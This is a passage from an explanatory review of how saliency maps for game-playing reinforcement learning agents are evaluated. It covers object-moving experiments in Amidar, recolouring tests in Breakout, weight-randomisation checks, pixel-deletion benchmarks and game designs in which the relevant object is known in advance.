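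The Amidar experiment also supports the maps in one respect, because they highlighted the score and changing the score changed how the agent played. A person grading the maps by common sense would have counted that highlighting as a mistake.

The remaining experiment tested whether enemies become more salient as they approach the player. For object saliency, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship in 1,000 frames of ordinary play. When they moved the enemies closer to or further from the player, the correlations for the five enemies were between −0.063 and 0.039.

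The researchers report no correlation for blur maps either, but the appendix shows that nearer enemies were somewhat more salient in ordinary play. The correlation between distance and saliency was negative for all five enemies, from −0.191 to −0.320. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one correlation remained clearly negative, at −0.126. That enemy had the largest sample, so they could have missed a weak effect for the others. Still, something other than distance, such as where on the board the enemies tend to be when they are close, probably explains much of the pattern in ordinary play.

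Object labels made these experiments possible. Because ToyBox supplies object positions, a program could move an enemy and measure the saliency at its new position. Without labels, someone would have had to find the enemies by eye in thousands of maps. Atrey and colleagues note that editing the picture could also move the Breakout bricks, but with more work.

The experiments cover two games and one kind of agent, and the researchers chose the explanations by watching videos for interesting patterns. They don't recommend repeated changes for agents with a memory layer, because such agents can remember what happened before a change. Huber and colleagues raise the more basic objection that when an explanation fails, the map may be unfaithful, or people may have misread a faithful map. If the Amidar agent had memorised a route and didn't react to enemies, a faithful map would show no effect of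 distance.

### Where saliency predicted behaviour

Beylier and colleagues had more success with their behavioural tests. In Breakout, they changed the colour of the bricks and compared the average reward over ten games with the reward in the normal game:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

A value of 0 means the change made no difference, and −1 means the agent scored nothing. DQN and QR-DQN agents, which had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, came close to −1 during training. A2C and PPO agents, with about 20%, stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any agent, so the DQN agents weren't simply reacting to new colours anywhere on the screen.

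The comparison covers only four algorithms in two groups, and the groups differ in more than their saliency. The replay-memory experiment helps because it varied the saliency within one algorithm, and the DQN agents with less saliency on the bricks coped better with the new colour. But saliency didn't predict the size of the loss in any simple way. A2C and PPO agents had a fifth of their saliency on the bricks and lost almost nothing. They may use the positions of the bricks but not their colour, in which case recolouring the bricks wouldn't show whether these agents use them.

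Beylier and colleagues set up 100 trials of custom Pong in which an agent could reach either of the two balls but not both. They tested 20 agents from each version of the game. The agents mostly went for the ball that was more salient on their saliency maps, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this.

Anyone who knew the rewards could have guessed most of these choices without a saliency map. The map was more useful in the distractor version, where the agents occasionally chose the unrewarded second ball. The rewards alone wouldn't predict those choices, but the saliency on that ball matched them. This evidence would be even more convincing if, among agents trained on the same version, those with more saliency on the second ball also chose it more often.

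The test with moving buttons is less convincing. A simulated arm has to press one of four buttons, and the colour of a display shows which one. Agents had more saliency on the arm's joint and muscle signals than on the picture, so Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 centimetres. These agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009).

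That result fits the suspicion, but it compares agents trained on different tasks. If the original agents had memorised the positions, they should start to miss when the buttons move, but this comparison doesn't test that. The new agents also performed very badly, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so their saliency may be typical of agents that haven't learned the task.

Atrey and colleagues' survey includes two other successful predictions, both from Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they put an extra pellet next to a path it had taken in training. The agent repeated its old moves and left the pellet uneaten. In Space Invaders, an agent preferred to shoot from the far left, which worked well against aliens in a triangular formation. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent kept the same strategy and failed.

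Saliency seems to predict behaviour best when it indicates a broad weakness, such as dependence on the bricks or on a memorised route. It did much worse in Amidar, where it was used to predict how one agent's behaviour would change with the details of the scene. This is a problem because people usually want a saliency map to explain a particular decision.

### Scrambling the network

One test of saliency maps that needs no object labels is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. Huber and colleagues did this for DQN agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They randomised the output layer first, then the layer before it, and so on down to the input. At each stage, they compared the new map with the original, using 1,000 states per game and three measures of similarity. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on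 what the randomised layers had learned.

They tested five methods that all change the picture and observe the output:

- **Occlusion** covers one square at a time with a plain colour.
- **The blur method** is that of Greydanus and colleagues.
- **SARFA** is the method that Puri and colleagues developed for explaining a particular move.
- **RISE** covers many random parts of the picture at once and averages the results.
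- **LIME** divides the picture into regions, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the outputs.

Most of the maps changed a lot. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps stayed fairly similar after the output layer had lost its training. The way it computes saliency explains this. It adds up the squared changes in all the action outputs. Suppose a blur changes the activity of the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$, and the output layer has random weights $W$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. With $m$ actions, the expected total is

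$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W \Delta h \rVert^2 = m\,\sigma^2\,\lVert \Delta h \rVert^2$$

Even with a random output layer, the map gives high saliency to any spot that strongly affects the hidden layer. When Huber and colleagues measured only the change in the chosen action's output, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Covering spots in black instead of blurring them made little difference. LIME also looked suspicious on one measure that compares edges, but probably only because it divides the picture into the same regions every time.

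The gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps of Beylier and colleagues would do even worse at this stage of the test, because they are computed only up to the last hidden layer and randomising the output layer wouldn't change them at all.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map of random noise that depended on the weights would also change at every stage. Huber and colleagues therefore treat the test as a way to find methods that don't work rather than to rank the others.

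### Uncovering and deleting pixels

To rank the methods, Huber and colleagues started with a completely covered picture and uncovered 84 of its 7,056 positions at each step, starting with the most salient. If the map is faithful, the agent's output should rise quickly, so the score is the area under the curve of outputs. They chose not to delete pixels from the full picture because these saliency methods already work by covering parts of it.

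They measured two outputs. One was the Q-value of the action, divided by its value for the full picture. The other was the advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the average over all actions. If "up", "stay" and "down" have Q-values of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.87, the advantage of "up" is only about 0.017. They covered the pixels either in black or with random noise. These are the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man from an earlier version of Huber and colleagues' paper:

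| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Occlusion scored best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, but only when the test covered pixels in black. When the test used noise instead, a random map beat both, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders it had the highest advantage score of all the methods in the main comparison. Occlusion and SARFA also covered pixels in black to make their maps in this comparison. When the researchers switched occlusion to grey, its Q-value score with noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98, and its scores with black fell to about the level of a random map. The test therefore partly measures whether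 the map and the test cover pixels in a similar way.

The 3.08 for occlusion is suspiciously high. A full picture has a normalised Q-value of 1, so if the area is the average height of the curve, the partly covered pictures averaged about three times the Q-value of the full one. A plausible reason is that covering a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can raise the Q-value. An occlusion map then ranks that ghost near the bottom, and the test uncovers it last. Until then, the picture shows a maze with pellets and few ghosts, which can keep the Q-value high. The map therefore gets a high score for leaving the ghost covered, although the decision may depend on that ghost.

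Helmboldt (2022), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, did delete pixels, and measured the effect on play instead of on a single output. At every step of a Breakout game, the program computed a saliency map of the full picture, deleted the most salient pixels, and let the agent act on what was left. Helmboldt used two DQN agents with average scores of 38 and 380, and recorded how much the program had to delete before the agent's score fell to 5% of normal:

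| Map | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| LIME, with large irregular regions | not within 10% | 1.4% |
| LIME, with horizontal strips | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| SmoothGrad | not within 10% | not within 10% |

Half a percent of an 84-by-84 frame is about 35 pixels. With relevance propagation, the program deleted the ball and part of the paddle, and the agent could no longer play, as expected. With RISE, it deleted a patch of bricks on the right and left the ball and paddle untouched, but the agent's play also collapsed. A person would hardly notice that change. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and also found that DQN agents depend heavily on the wall.

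An evaluation based on the ball's label would have given relevance propagation a high score and RISE a score near zero, but the deletion test suggests that both methods marked something the agent needs. A map with little saliency on the ball can therefore correctly show part of the agent's strategy.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern, because Helmboldt played only one game for each method and percentage. The scores fluctuated widely, and a single bad game could put a method below the limit. The weaker agent sometimes even doubled its score when SmoothGrad chose the pixels to delete.

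Deletion also can't test whether the agent uses empty space. SmoothGrad mostly marked background that was already black, so deleting it changed nothing. That made SmoothGrad look bad, perhaps rightly, but deletion would also change nothing if a map correctly marked a tunnel through the wall. Testing whether the agent depends on the tunnel requires filling it with bricks.

Object labels can improve these tests. A program could delete every pixel of one labelled object for a whole game, instead of the top 1% of pixels, then repeat this for each of the other objects. The drop in score would give a relevance label for that object and agent without using a saliency map. The Pong version with an invisible opponent is one such test. Deleting pairs of objects as well would reveal cases where the agent can use either the ball or the opponent's paddle when the other is missing.

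### Games in which the relevant object is known

It would be simpler to know from the start which object the agent has to use. Researchers can make an image classifier depend on a known feature by adding an artificial one to the pictures and making the correct answer depend on it. Helmboldt describes a variant with a hidden trigger, a small pattern that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. A good explanation of that answer should highlight the trigger.

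Huber and colleagues doubt that this carries over easily to game-playing agents. There is no fixed set of pictures to alter, and the agent doesn't label what is in them. It is also unclear how an agent that plans for later rewards should react to an artificial feature.

The rules of a game can't guarantee that an agent ignores something useless, as the unrewarded ball in custom Pong shows. But the rules can guarantee that a successful agent uses something. Suppose a square on the screen is red or green at random, red means "up" and green means "down", and nothing else in the agent's input is related to the colour. Let $u$ be the fraction of trials in which the agent's action depends on the square. In the other trials, the agent can only be right half the time. If $a$ is the fraction of correct actions, then

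$$a \le u + \frac{1-u}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \ge 2a - 1$$

An agent that is right in 99% of trials must therefore use the square in at least 98% of them. A saliency map that misses the square would be wrong in nearly all trials.

The button task of Beylier and colleagues is close to this design. The display's colour determines which of four buttons is correct, so an agent that presses the right one in 95% of trials must depend on the display in at least 93% of them, provided no other input reveals the colour. But pressing a button takes many steps, and once the arm is moving towards one, its position can indicate which button to press. A faithful map of the later steps might therefore not mark the display at all. The 93% figure applies to whole trials rather than individual steps, so the best frames for testing a map are those just after the colour appears.

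Pong with an invisible opponent could serve the same purpose if agents were trained on it from the start. Nothing else on the screen would show where the ball is going, so an agent that reliably returns it would have to use the ball. Delfosse and colleagues have shown that an agent can learn to play well without information about the opponent. The game would also need some randomness, because an agent could otherwise memorise a winning sequence of moves. In their version, the emulator adds randomness by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one.

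Another approach is to use an agent whose decisions anyone can read. In one Skiing frame, Delfosse and colleagues' decision tree chooses "right" because the horizontal distance between the player and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. One could put an object detector in front of the tree so that the whole system takes an image as input. One could then check whether a saliency map of that decision marks the player and the flag.

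This would work for methods that cover or blur parts of the picture. Gradient maps would fail simply because a tree's output stays constant until a distance crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Passing would also show only that a method can explain the tree, since the neural network that the tree imitates may reach the same action in another way.
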